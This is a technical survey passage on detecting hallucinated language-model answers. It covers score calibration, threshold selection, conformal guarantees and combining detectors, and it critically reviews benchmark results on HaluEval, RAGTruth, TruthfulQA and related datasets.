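A risk score is *calibrated* if about 80% of the answers that score 0.8 are hallucinated, about 30% of those that score 0.3, and so on. Even a very good NLI model's contradiction score may not be calibrated in this sense, because it estimates the probability of the "contradiction" label in an NLI dataset rather than the probability that an answer is hallucinated. Cosine distance isn't a probability.

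A score can rank answers well but be poorly calibrated, or be well calibrated but useless for ranking. *Expected calibration error* (ECE), a common measure of miscalibration, groups answers with similar scores and averages the gap between the score and the share of correct answers in each group. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on SimpleQA, Chauhan and colleagues found that the average cosine between an answer and ten samples had an AUROC of 0.79 but an ECE of 0.56. Only 31% of the answers were correct, while the cosines, read as probabilities, implied high confidence in nearly all of them. On HotpotQA, a version of semantic entropy that uses word probabilities had an ECE of only 0.07 but an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance. Its ECE was low because 93% of the answers were correct, so uniformly high confidence was nearly accurate.

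*Temperature scaling* divides a model's logits by a constant T before the softmax. Developers choose the T that makes the probabilities best fit a set of labelled examples. For a single probability p, the logit is log(p/(1 − p)), and the sharpening function above is temperature scaling with T = 0.5. Values of T above 1 pull probabilities towards 0.5 instead, but the order of the probabilities stays the same in both cases.

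With the three logits of an NLI model, however, temperature scaling can change the order of the contradiction scores. Suppose one pair of texts has logits of 1 for contradiction, 1 for neutral and −9 for entailment, and a second pair has 1, 0 and 0. Their contradiction scores are 0.50 and 0.58. With T = 2, they become 0.50 and 0.45. The higher temperature moves probability from contradiction to the other two classes in the second pair. The first pair's score barely changes because contradiction and neutral have equal logits and entailment still has very little probability. A developer who rescales all three logits should therefore measure the AUROC again, as they should after dropping the neutral class.

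*Platt scaling* works for any score s, including cosine distances. It fits two numbers, a and b, in the formula

probability of hallucination = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b))

With a = 8 and b = −4, Platt scaling turns a cosine distance of 0.3 into a probability of 0.17, and 0.6 into 0.69. The scores keep their order as long as a is positive. *Isotonic regression* fits a step function that never decreases. It can follow more complicated patterns than Platt scaling, but it gives all scores on the same step the same probability.

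None of these methods helps much if the original scores are too coarse. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) asked language models to rate how likely e-mails were to be phishing. Claude Sonnet 4 used only 11 different values. The researchers chose a threshold on validation data to flag at most 1% of legitimate e-mails, but it flagged 4% of them in the test. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression gave exactly the same result because neither could separate tied scores. A consistency check that counts how many of ten sampled answers agree with the main one is just as coarse, with only 11 possible scores.

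Averaging several runs gives finer scores. With GPT-4o, averaging three runs instead of using one raised the number of distinct scores from 33 to 105. At thresholds that flagged about 0.5% of legitimate e-mails, recall rose from 28.5% to 73.2%. The extra runs added information that recalibrating a single run could not.

### Choosing a threshold

With calibrated scores, the best threshold follows from how bad each kind of error is. If missing a hallucination is k times as bad as flagging a correct answer, flagging is worthwhile when the risk of hallucination exceeds 1/(1 + k). For k = 9, the threshold is 0.1.

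Researchers often choose the threshold with the highest F1 instead. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove that for calibrated scores this threshold is half of the best achievable F1. We can roughly check this against the results Goswami and Kurra (2025) report for *HALT-RAG*, a detector that combines two NLI models. On summaries, their best F1 was 0.776, so the predicted threshold is 0.388, and they chose 0.377. On dialogue, the predicted threshold is 0.370, but they chose 0.421, probably because they also required a precision of at least 0.70. Their precision was 0.706, just above that minimum.

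Lipton and colleagues prove that when a score contains no information, flagging every answer is always the best policy for maximizing F1. The resulting F1 is 2b/(1 + b), where b is the share of wrong answers. If 60 of 1,000 answers are wrong, flagging all 1,000 gives an F1 of 0.113, while flagging 100 at random catches six wrong answers on average, for an F1 of about 0.075.

Li and colleagues fed each baseline's scores into a logistic regression that gives the two classes equal total weight, then chose the threshold between 0.1 and 0.9 with the best F1. If a score is useless, the regression outputs about 0.5 for every answer, so any lower threshold flags them all. This probably explains why embedding divergence flagged nearly every Qwen reply in the MetaQA test. If 31 of the 500 replies were hallucinated, as the published Qwen figures imply, flagging every reply would give an F1 of 0.117.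 All three baselines scored slightly lower, with 0.112 for BERTScore, 0.113 for embedding divergence and 0.115 for NLI contradiction.

Choosing a threshold and measuring its performance on the same answers makes it look better than it is, because the choice partly fits chance features of the sample. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, measured this bias for a medical questionnaire. They treated the records of 44,503 people as the whole population and drew 1,000 samples at each of several sizes. In each sample they picked the cutoff with the best combination of recall and false positive rate. Samples of 100 people overstated recall by 6.4 percentage points on average, and samples of 1,000 by 1.8. About 10% of the people had major depression, so a sample of 100 contained around ten cases.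 A test of 100 answers from a chatbot that is usually right would contain similarly few hallucinations.

Tuning for F1 is especially prone to such accidents. If 12 of 200 answers are wrong and the score is useless, flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.113. But the answer with the highest score has a 6% chance of being wrong, and flagging only that answer would then give 0.154. In that case, tuning would lead to a threshold that flags almost nothing, even though the best policy by F1 is to flag everything. According to Lipton and colleagues' formula, this particular danger disappears above about 260 answers when 6% are wrong.

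The remedy is to choose the threshold on one labelled set and report results on another. Goswami and Kurra do part of this by training on four fifths of their data and scoring the remaining fifth, in rotation, so no classifier scores its own training examples. But they appear to choose the threshold on the same scores they report, which leaves a bias that should be small on a dataset as large as HaluEval.

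A separate test set drawn from the same source doesn't show how well a threshold works elsewhere. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) used 500 labelled answers to find a threshold for each target recall from 0 to 1, then measured how far the actual recall on TriviaQA was from the target. The table shows the average gap for Llama-3-8B.

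| Score | Threshold set on TriviaQA | On Natural Questions | On GSM8K (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
| Total pairwise similarity of the samples | 0.041 | 0.033 | 0.169 |
| Kernel Language Entropy | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.173 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 |

With a gap of 0.17 between target and actual recall, a developer who aims to catch 80% of hallucinations might catch only 63%, or might catch 97% and flag many more correct answers than planned. Semantic entropy was one of the few methods, out of 19, whose thresholds worked fairly well across all the datasets. Threshold-free measures such as AUROC don't show which methods have stable thresholds.

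### When most answers are correct

Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 94% of the HotpotQA questions correctly in tests by Chauhan and colleagues. Suppose a check with 80% recall and a 20% false positive rate screens 1,000 such answers.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Correct answers | 188 | 752 | 940 |

Of the 236 flags, 188 are false alarms, so precision is 20%. Precision would reach 50% at the same recall only if the false positive rate fell to about 5%.

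The check may still be worth running. Of the 764 answers that pass, 12 (1.6%) are wrong, compared with 6% of all answers. If flagged answers go to an LLM judge, the judge reads 236 answers instead of 1,000. If the check blocks flagged answers, users lose one in five correct answers, which is too many for most products.

The same arithmetic applies to published results. Goswami and Kurra report a precision of 71% for summaries. Their precision, recall and accuracy are consistent with a test set containing equal numbers of hallucinated and faithful texts, and imply a false positive rate of 34%. If only 6% of the summaries were hallucinated, the same recall and false positive rate would produce 51 correct flags and 323 false ones per 1,000 summaries, a precision of 14%. A precision floor of 0.70 on balanced data therefore does little to limit false flags in use, where hallucinations may be much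 rarer.

Calibrated probabilities need a similar correction, which is simplest in terms of odds. A risk of 0.9 on balanced data means odds of 9 to 1. Multiplying these by the odds of a wrong answer in use, 0.06/0.94, gives odds of 0.57, or a risk of 36%. This assumes that only the proportions have changed, and that hallucinations score as they did in the test data. The correction is an increasing transformation, so the ranking stays the same.

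### Conformal thresholds

*Conformal prediction* offers a way to choose a threshold with a guaranteed error rate. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain that it works with any score and requires no assumption about how the scores are distributed. *The Semantic Illusion* adapts it to hallucinations, in order to test embedding checks. With the correct rounding, the procedure is:

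1. Collect n answers that people have confirmed as hallucinated and that played no part in building the score.
2. Score them and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose α, the share of hallucinations that the check may miss. Compute (n + 1)α and round it down to a whole number k.
4. Flag every new answer that scores at least as high as the kth lowest score in the list.

Here are 19 invented scores of hallucinated answers:

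0.12, 0.18, 0.25, 0.31, 0.36, 0.40, 0.44, 0.49, 0.53, 0.57, 0.61, 0.66, 0.70, 0.74, 0.79, 0.83, 0.88, 0.92, 0.96

If α is 10%, (19 + 1) × 0.10 = 2, so the threshold is the second lowest score, 0.18. If the next hallucinated answer comes from the same source as these, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the order. The check misses it only if it scores below 0.18, which puts it in one of the two lowest places. The chance of that is 2/20, or 10%, so *coverage*, the share of hallucinations that the check flags, is 90% on average.

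The same argument shows why the rank must be rounded down. If α is 12%, the calculation gives 2.4. Rounding down keeps the threshold at 0.18 and the chance of a miss at 10%, within the limit. Rounding up moves the threshold to 0.25 and the chance to 15%, which breaks the guarantee. *The Semantic Illusion* prints the formula with rounding up, which is wrong here but correct in the standard procedure of Angelopoulos and Bates, who count from the other end of the list. With 595 calibration examples and α at 5%, the error raises the chance of a miss to only 5.03%. With 19 examples and α at 2%, it reduces coverage to 95%, below the required 98%.

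Rounding down gives zero in that last case, so there is no usable threshold and the check has to flag everything. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) gives the general minimum of 1/α − 1 examples. For 95% coverage, the minimum is 19 hallucinated answers. If only 6% of a model's answers are wrong, somebody would have to label over 300 answers to find that many.

Even with enough examples, the guarantee holds only on average over the calibration sets a developer might have collected. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes how coverage varies from one set to another. The standard deviation of coverage is roughly √(α(1 − α)/(n + 2)), or 6.5 percentage points for the 19 scores with α at 10%. In that case, the threshold's true coverage has about an 8% chance of being below 80%. With 595 examples and α at 5%, the standard deviation is less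 than one percentage point.

A developer who wants confidence in one particular threshold can use a stricter rule. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) mentions the Neyman-Pearson umbrella algorithm, which also picks a threshold from the sorted scores of one class, but keeps that class's error rate below the limit with high probability. To be 95% confident that the check misses at most 10% of hallucinations, a developer needs at least 29 hallucinated examples, and with exactly 29, the threshold must be the lowest score among them.

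Guaranteed coverage doesn't limit false alarms, because correct answers play no part in setting the threshold. If the score were a random number, a threshold that flags 90% of hallucinated answers would also flag 90% of correct ones. *The Semantic Illusion* warns that such a guarantee can hold while the check flags nearly everything. Angelopoulos and Bates note more generally that the guarantee holds for any score, but its usefulness depends on how good the score is.

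Developers can instead calibrate on correct answers, which bounds the false positive rate but not recall. These examples are also much easier to collect when most answers are right. Bista and colleagues did this with 2,000 legitimate e-mails and a limit of 1%, so their system flagged an e-mail only if at most 19 of the 2,000 scored at least as high. With Claude Sonnet 4, the false positive rate fell from 4.0% to 0.8% and recall fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. With GPT-4o, whose scores took only ten values, recall fell from 88.7% to 56.4%, which the researchers consider too low to use.

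Both versions assume that new answers come from the same source as the calibration examples. If a new language model, a different subject or a change of encoder breaks that assumption, the developer needs a new calibration set.

### Combining several scores

Adding a second score, unlike recalibrating the first, can improve the ranking. The usual method is logistic regression, which extends Platt scaling to several inputs. It learns a weight for each score from labelled answers. Suppose it learns

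risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(4C + 2D − 3))

where C is the contradiction score against a source and D is the cosine distance from that source. An answer with C = 0.7 and D = 0.1 gets a risk of 0.50. One with C = 0.5 and D = 0.6 gets 0.55, so it ranks as more suspect despite its lower contradiction score. The combination helps if the two scores tend to fail on different answers. If neither can separate Sydney from Canberra, no choice of weights will do it.

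HALT-RAG divides the source and the generated text into windows of 320 tokens and runs two NLI models on the resulting pairs. Goswami and Kurra take the highest and average NLI probabilities across windows and add simple features such as text length and word overlap. For summaries and dialogue, they combine all of these with logistic regression, followed by isotonic regression. For question answering, a linear support vector machine classifier worked better, and Platt scaling turns its output into probabilities.

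The researchers removed parts of the system to see what each contributed on summaries.

| Version | F1 |
|---|---|
| Full system | 0.768 |
| Without length and overlap features | 0.755 |
| With one NLI model instead of two | 0.750 |
| Without contradiction scores | 0.747 |
| Without entailment scores | 0.723 |

Every part helps a little, and entailment helps most. Goswami and Kurra note that this may be because unsupported statements may be more common than direct contradictions in HaluEval. The second NLI model adds only 1.8 points of F1 and requires a good deal of extra computation, which they did not measure.

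The system can also abstain on uncertain cases. Leaving the least confident 10% of summaries undecided raised precision from 71% to 80%, with F1 almost unchanged. On dialogue, precision rose from 71% to 78%, but F1 fell from 0.739 to 0.724. A person or another system has to judge the undecided cases.

The broadest evidence on combinations comes from Chauhan and colleagues, who used four language models' answers to questions on facts, mathematics, reading and programming, as well as long factual texts. The combinations drew on signals including agreement between samples, word probabilities and the model's judgement of its own answer. The best trained combination had a higher AUROC than the best single score in 30 of 32 settings. Some gains were substantial, such as from 0.832 to 0.898 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on a mathematics dataset, but many were small, such as from 0.845 to 0.863 on SimpleQA.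 The study chose both the best single score and the best of four combination methods by their test results, so selection bias favours both sides of the comparison.

Simple methods achieved most of the gain with only 100 to 200 labelled answers. Logistic regression was the most reliable overall. Random forests, which average many decision trees, did slightly better in some settings but needed more labels. Bakman and colleagues also found that combining scores helps even with very little labelled data, and that a plain average of the scores can be very effective.

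Variety among the inputs appears to matter more than their number. For short answers, combining scores that used only the text of the samples beat the best single score of that kind in 19 of 20 settings. Combining word-probability scores from a single answer beat the best of those scores in only 11 of 20, presumably because they are so similar to each other. Extra inputs can also make results worse. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on HotpotQA, the text-only combination reached an AUROC of 0.857, while the best combination of all the scores reached 0.822.

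Chauhan and colleagues also trained combinations of scores on one dataset and tested them on another of the same kind, such as a second set of mathematics problems. The combinations beat the best single score in 23 of 28 settings, tied in two and lost in three. Their AUROC was never more than 0.03 below that of combinations trained on the target dataset. The researchers did not test transfer between different kinds of task or between language models, and they expect that it could be considerably worse.

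The transfer results are also AUROCs, which don't show whether the probabilities remain calibrated. Gemini 2.5 Flash was wrong on 7% of the HotpotQA questions and 69% of the SimpleQA ones. A logistic regression trained on HotpotQA could therefore rank SimpleQA answers well and still give most of the wrong ones a low risk. A developer who applies it to new questions needs at least a small labelled sample of those questions to reset the threshold.

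## How the checks perform on real and constructed errors

Each question in the HaluEval dataset comes with a source passage, a correct answer and a false one. In *The Semantic Illusion*, Debu Sinha reports that a combination of embedding and NLI checks flagged about 95% of the false answers, but also flagged every correct one. Marín reports that on the same dataset, plain cosine similarity between the question and answer embeddings separates correct from false answers almost perfectly. Most of the disagreement comes from how the two studies set up their tests, and some of it from peculiarities of HaluEval.

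### Swapped answers and on-topic errors

Sinha scored answers against their source documents. The risk score is the average of three parts:

1. 1 minus the highest cosine between the answer and any source passage, using the encoder BGE-base.
2. 1 minus the entailment probability of the answer's least supported sentence, using bart-large-mnli and the best passage for each sentence.
3. The share of the answer's content words that have no similar word in the source.

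The conformal procedure then set a threshold at which the check should flag 95% of hallucinations.

| Dataset | Origin of the false answers | Hallucinations flagged | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers to other questions on related topics | 95.8% | 0% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT, on request | 94.5% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | Ordinary output of six language models | 94.5% | 87.7% |
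| WikiBio | GPT-3's biographies | 96.5% | 50% |

On the swapped answers, the average risk was 0.49 for false answers and 0.11 for correct ones, and the two groups did not overlap. On HaluEval, the averages were 0.33 for false answers and 0.30 for correct ones. Each of the three parts, used alone, flagged at least 98% of HaluEval's correct answers, and a larger commercial encoder from OpenAI flagged all of them.

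Only RAGTruth and WikiBio contain mistakes from ordinary generation. Researchers asked ChatGPT to write HaluEval's false answers, although Sinha counts all of the last three datasets as real hallucinations.

Sinha also gave 200 HaluEval answers to an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, which flagged only 7% of the correct answers but caught only 67% of the hallucinations. The 7% isn't directly comparable with the combined check's 100%, because the two rates were measured at different levels of coverage. Sinha estimates that the combined check would flag about 78% of correct answers if it caught the same share of hallucinations as the judge, so the judge still has a large advantage. The judge's false positive rate is based on about 100 correct answers, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.4% to 13.7%, and an appendix gives the rate as 11%. The judge outputs only "faithful" or "hallucination", with no threshold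 to lower, so the experiment doesn't measure how many correct answers it would flag if it caught 95% of hallucinations.

### How firm these numbers are

Some of the other rates are based on very few correct answers. About 92% of the 238 WikiBio texts contain hallucinations, so only around 19 are correct. With a sample that small, a measured rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 70%. The RAGTruth percentages are consistent with the check flagging 52 of 55 hallucinated answers and 57 of 65 correct ones. Sinha also splits the RAGTruth rate by model family and by task and finds 85% to 90% in every group, but with roughly 20 correct answers per group, the true rates could still differ considerably.

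The HaluEval result is firmer, and also stranger. A score made of random numbers would flag equal shares of hallucinated and correct answers. Sinha's check did worse than that at every threshold in the paper:

| Coverage target | Hallucinations flagged | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.0% | 100% |
| 95% | 94.3% | 100% |
| 90% | 90.6% | 99.5% |
| 80% | 80.6% | 90.2% |

The answers the check scored as least risky were nearly all false, yet the average risk score was slightly higher for false answers than for correct ones. The average of scores between 0 and 1 equals the share of answers above a threshold, averaged over all thresholds, so the check must do better than guessing at some higher threshold. It might therefore catch a minority of hallucinations with fewer false alarms. Sinha gives no results for that range, so the evidence doesn't establish the claim that no threshold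 works.

At least one NLI method detects hallucinations far better than guessing. Sinha tested a combination of two NLI models in the style of HALT-RAG, the detector by Goswami and Kurra. It caught 93.2% of the hallucinations but also flagged 57% of the correct answers, which is too many false alarms for most products.

Hallucinations score higher than correct answers on both WikiBio (0.162 against 0.066) and HaluEval (0.332 against 0.302), though the gap is much smaller on HaluEval. Sinha nevertheless describes the WikiBio result as the opposite of HaluEval's and builds a theory on this supposed reversal.

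It may still be true that older models invent facts outright while newer ones make subtle errors that stay close to the source. Sinha read 30 examples from each dataset and found mostly invented biographical facts in WikiBio and mostly subtle rewordings in HaluEval. However, the two datasets also differ in task, answer length and whether someone requested the errors. RAGTruth, which uses the same tasks for all models, provides no evidence of a trend, with a false positive rate of 89% for OpenAI's models and 86% for the weaker Llama-2 family.

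### False answers from one person's memory

Marín wanted errors that nobody had instructed a language model to produce. A non-expert answered questions from memory, even when that meant making up an answer. Marín paired each false answer with a verified one of similar length, which gave 212 pairs on nine subjects, including programming, finance and medicine. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote false answers to the same questions on request.

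Marín then counted how often the right answer had a higher cosine similarity with the question than the false answer did. Guessing would give 50%. The ranges cover four encoders.

| Author of the false answers | Right answer closer to the question | Cosine between right and false answer |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (HaluEval) | 88–97% | 0.10–0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73–76% | 0.86–0.96 |
| One person, from memory | 69–78% | 0.72–0.92 |

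The NLI model, which also received only the question and the answer, picked the right answer in 57.5% of the human-written pairs, and its AUROC was 0.536. Marín reports no AUROC for cosine on these pairs. It could be well below 0.69 to 0.78, because choosing between two answers to the same question is easier than judging one answer alone. Some questions produce high cosines whatever the answer, which affects AUROC but cancels out within a pair.

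Results varied widely by subject. The right answer was closer in 56.9% of pairs where answers tend to follow a template, as with descriptions of programming commands, and in 87.8% of pairs where the false explanation used vocabulary from a neighbouring field. A developer who tests a check on general science questions could easily overestimate how well it will do on software questions.

All the human errors came from one English speaker, whose habits may not be typical. A person guessing about tax rules may also make different mistakes from a language model. The match in length is a strength, though, because it removes a clue that many datasets leave in.

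Marín also tested the directional index on errors that other researchers had labelled. The index compares the movement from question to answer with the usual movement for good answers. On 900 claims from ExpertQA, where specialists judged answers in their own fields, NLI had an AUROC of 0.452 and the index's was 0.243 higher. On 102 sentences from the WikiBio biographies, NLI's AUROC was 0.131 higher than the index's. On 81 passages from a third dataset, FELM, the two were about equal.

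Marín argues that ExpertQA's errors are mostly invented content outside the normal vocabulary of an answer, while WikiBio mixes these with small factual substitutions. This explanation is plausible, but nobody labelled the errors by type independently of the scores, so it could fit almost any pattern of wins and losses.

### Why HaluEval looks both easy and hopeless

Sinha measures an answer's distance from the source passage, while Marín's cosine measures its closeness to the question. A false answer can be as close to the source as the right answer but repeat more or less of the question.

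They also use different measures of success. An AUROC averages over all thresholds, while Sinha's false positive rate describes one very demanding threshold. Suppose the risk scores of hallucinated and correct answers follow two bell curves of the same width. The false positive rate at 95% coverage then follows from the AUROC:

| AUROC | Correct answers flagged at 95% coverage |
|---|---|
| 0.748 (Marín's NLI result on HaluEval) | 76% |
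| 0.805 (Marín's index that compares question and source) | 67% |
| 0.941 (Marín's cosine result) | 29% |

By the same calculation, the NLI combination that flagged 57% of correct answers would have an AUROC of about 0.82. A paper could present the same scores as a failure or as a respectable result, depending on which measure it reported. The difference in measures can't explain everything, however, because a rate of 100% is worse than we would expect from any of these AUROCs.

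The form of the answers probably accounts for part of the rest. In *ChainPoll*, Friel and Sanyal (2023) found that false answers in the question-answering part of HaluEval average 66 characters, the length of a full sentence, while correct ones average 14, enough for a name or a date. *The Illusion of Progress* also finds that hallucinated answers in HaluEval are longer.

This difference could easily mislead a check that uses the source. In Sinha's formula, the NLI model receives the answer without the question. The right answer "Canberra" makes no claim that a passage could entail, while the false answer "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is a complete statement whose words mostly occur in the passage. Bare names may also have low cosine similarity with long passages. Correct answers would then look suspicious because they are short, which would explain how the check could do worse than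 guessing. Sinha doesn't test this, but matching the answers for length would be a simple way to do it.

*Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) examines 15,443 pairs of answers to questions about financial filings, which have the same problem as HaluEval. Hallucinated answers average 76.5 words and faithful ones 35.0. The shortest hallucinated answer has 28 words, while the median faithful answer has 25. A rule that flags every answer of 28 words or more would therefore catch all the hallucinations and clear more than half of the faithful answers. Digits are a much weaker clue, appearing in 71.1% of hallucinated answers and 66.9% of faithful ones.

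### Which answers lie closer to the question

In Marín's HaluEval results with MiniLM, the right answer's cosine similarity with the question is on average 0.41 higher than the false answer's. We would expect the opposite if the false answers are full sentences that repeat the question and the right answers are bare names.

Another of Marín's figures makes this result hard to trust. With MiniLM, the average cosine between the right and the false answer to the same HaluEval question is only 0.11, about what one would expect from unrelated texts, even though both answers should be about the same subject. In Sinha's scores, HaluEval's false answers are almost as close to the source as the right ones, so Marín's numbers look more like Sinha's for swapped answers. A programming mistake that paired right answers with false answers to other questions would produce this pattern, but the published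 figures aren't enough to tell whether that happened.

Marín thinks HaluEval's false answers are easy to detect because they carry traces of the instruction to make something up. But Claude wrote its false answers under a similar instruction, and they were about as hard to detect as the human ones, so the instruction alone can't be what makes HaluEval easy. Marín's explanation could still be right, because a newer model may leave fainter traces. Until someone repeats the measurement, the AUROC of 0.941 is weak evidence that similarity to the question can find false answers.

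### Below chance on TruthfulQA

On TruthfulQA's 817 pairs of a true answer and a popular misconception, both of Marín's baselines did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.365 for cosine similarity with the question and 0.311 for NLI. The directional index scored 0.535, roughly chance, when Marín excluded the test answers from computing its reference direction.

Reversing the score turns an AUROC of 0.311 into 0.689, so the NLI model did detect a difference between the two groups, but it was something other than truth. One likely cause is the hedged style of the true answers, noted earlier. Another is that a true answer may reject what the question presupposes, which counts against it when the question is the only comparison text.

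Reversing the score would not work in practice. The same NLI score had an AUROC of 0.748 on HaluEval, so reversing it would lower the AUROC there to 0.252. A live system receives both kinds of question without labels to tell them apart.

### Newly generated answers

HaluEval can also be used without its ready-made answers. *CHORD*, for instance, gives a language model only the passage and the question, then tests detectors on the answers it writes. This avoids the difference in form between HaluEval's right and false answers.

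In *OpenHalDet*, Li and colleagues generated new answers to questions from many datasets, had GPT-4o-mini label them, and ran each detector on the same answers. Two detectors compare the answer with five more sampled answers, one using BERTScore and the other an NLI model's contradiction score. In the third, self-evaluation, the model that wrote the answer judges whether it is correct. The table shows AUROCs for two of the four main models.

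| Dataset | BERTScore, Llama-3.1-8B | NLI, Llama-3.1-8B | Self-evaluation, Llama-3.1-8B | BERTScore, Qwen3-14B | NLI, Qwen3-14B | Self-evaluation, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.874 | 0.920 | 0.878 | 0.685 | 0.826 | 0.861 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.611 | 0.666 | 0.551 | 0.660 | 0.671 | 0.598 |
| HaluEval | 0.817 | 0.795 | 0.752 | 0.748 | 0.656 | 0.787 |
| RAGTruth | 0.700 | 0.713 | 0.730 | 0.541 | 0.700 | 0.540 |

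Detecting errors in HaluEval looks neither trivial nor impossible here. NLI is also above chance on TruthfulQA, with an AUROC of 0.66 or 0.67 for all four models. The low score in Marín's test therefore comes from the ready-made answers and the choice of comparison text, and doesn't mean that NLI must fail on these questions.

No method scores best in every test. On HaluEval, the AUROC of the NLI check was 0.795 for Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.538 for Qwen3-8B, so a developer can't assume that a check that worked for one language model will work for its replacement. Some of the variation is probably noise. For example, the HotpotQA results for Qwen3-8B are consistent with a test set that has only 64 possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so the AUROC of 0.969 for self-evaluation there is unreliable.

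The BERTScore and NLI checks compared each answer only with the other samples, even on RAGTruth, where a source passage was available. Only self-evaluation could use the passage, because its prompt included the original input. The BERTScore and NLI results are therefore no substitute for comparing the same answers with their sources.

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compared six methods on 600 answers from four small models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Self-evaluation had the highest AUROC over all the answers, at 0.688, compared with 0.584 for NLI and 0.510 for an LLM judge.

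These figures combine three datasets with very different error rates. The models were wrong on 93% of the TruthfulQA questions and 74% of the Natural Questions questions, but on only 2.5% of the multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge. A detector that ignored the answer and used only its dataset's error rate as the score would have an AUROC of about 0.91, higher than every method in the study. The combined figures may therefore reflect how well a method recognises the type of question. The results for single datasets are more informative. NLI had an AUROC of 0.62 on TruthfulQA and 0.41 on Natural Questions.

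Cherif also reversed the scores of three methods, including the judge, after finding that they were inverted. For the third method, which retrieves evidence from outside the source, this lowered the combined AUROC from 0.546 to 0.454. The judge's 0.510 doesn't show how well current judges perform either, because Cherif ran everything on one small graphics card and the judge gave nearly all answers the same score.

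### Specialised checkers and language-model judges

Researchers have also trained models specifically to decide whether a source supports a statement, and these fall between a general NLI model and a large judge. Yang and Huang compare several of them on questions that need two documents and on the question-answering part of RAGTruth. About 18% of the RAGTruth answers contain hallucinations, so flagging answers at random would give a precision of about 18%. Dashes mark combinations without a published result.

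| Method | Time per answer | Accuracy, two-document questions | Recall, RAGTruth | Precision, RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 25 ms | 52.9% | 73.1% | 20.4% |
| AlignScore-Large | 42 ms | 50.9% | 33.8% | 39.1% |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 165 ms | 80.6% | 38.1% | 25.7% |
| TrueTeacher | 280 ms | 84.8% | 32.5% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 520 ms | 81.2% | – | – |
| GPT-4-turbo as judge | – | – | 90.6% | 33.2% |

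On the two-document questions, MiniCheck performs as well as GPT-4o in a third of the time, and TrueTeacher does better than both. RAGTruth is much harder for the specialised models. HHEM detects most of the hallucinations there, but its precision is hardly better than random flagging. GPT-4-turbo detects nine in ten but also flags about 39% of the correct answers, so the 7% false-positive rate Sinha reports for GPT-4o-mini is not typical of LLM judges.

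Training a model on labelled hallucinations of the same kind helps more than increasing its size. RAG-HAT, a language model trained this way, reached 76.5% precision and 73.1% recall on the same RAGTruth questions.

Yang and Huang report even better figures for their own system, which groups related passages before running HHEM. On question answering, it reached 89.8% precision and 82.1% recall, a very large improvement over HHEM alone. Its recall was 42.4% for texts written from data tables and 67.2% for summaries, and they give 69.0% overall. But the other methods' results imply that about 61% of RAGTruth's hallucinated responses were written from data tables. With that weighting, overall recall would be only about 54%, so at least one of the published numbers is wrong. The system was also right on only 58% of HaluEval, so somebody should repeat the RAGTruth test before relying on its results.

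Small language models used as judges can perform worse than an NLI model. Oukelmoun and colleagues compressed three open models with seven to nine billion parameters to run on ordinary hardware and had them reason about each text before giving a verdict. On news summaries, Gemma 2 had an F1 of 0.589 and Llama 3.1 had 0.321, while the whole-document DeBERTa test described earlier had 0.638.

On summaries of dialogues, no method that Oukelmoun and colleagues tested worked well. An embedding check caught 51% of the hallucinated summaries with a precision of 19.6%, and their own claim-by-claim system caught up to 95% with a precision of 21% to 22%. Since precision barely changed while recall nearly doubled, the claim-by-claim system was mostly flagging more summaries. On biomedical questions, the embedding check did better than the whole-document NLI test, with an F1 of 0.603 against 0.429. Oukelmoun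 and colleagues suggest that the encoder has learned which medical statements are plausible. A simpler possible explanation is that, at the fixed threshold of 0.5, the embedding check flagged far more answers, which tends to raise F1 when hallucinations are common.

Current judges still make mistakes. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, gpt-6-sol tended to raise false alarms, while the much cheaper pplx tended to miss hallucinations.

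Checks that sample extra answers may need as much computation as a judge, or more. Friel and Sanyal, who work for Galileo, which sells hallucination detection, asked GPT-3.5 five times whether an answer contained a hallucination and used the share of "yes" votes as the score. This score had an average AUROC of 0.781 over four datasets, compared with 0.673 for SelfCheckGPT with BERTScore, which needed four times as much language-model computation. The models are from 2023, but the difference in computation still applies to any method that needs twenty samples.

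### A cheap check as a first filter

The usual argument for keeping embedding and NLI checks is that they are fast enough to run first and clear the answers that look safe, so that only the rest go to a judge. This works if the check lets few hallucinations through and clears a good share of the correct answers. The table shows the results above against that standard. The last false positive rate was calculated from the published precision and recall.

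| First check | Data | Hallucinations sent to the judge | Correct answers sent to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding, NLI and word overlap | Swapped answers | 95.8% | 0% |
| Same | HaluEval | 94.5% | 100% |
| Same | RAGTruth, all tasks | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| Two NLI models | HaluEval | 93.2% | 57% |
| HHEM | RAGTruth, questions | 73.1% | 62% |

Sinha's combined check would be useless as a filter on HaluEval, because every answer it cleared was false. On RAGTruth, it would reduce the judge's workload by about a tenth. HHEM would reduce it more, but at its usual threshold it would miss a quarter of the hallucinations.

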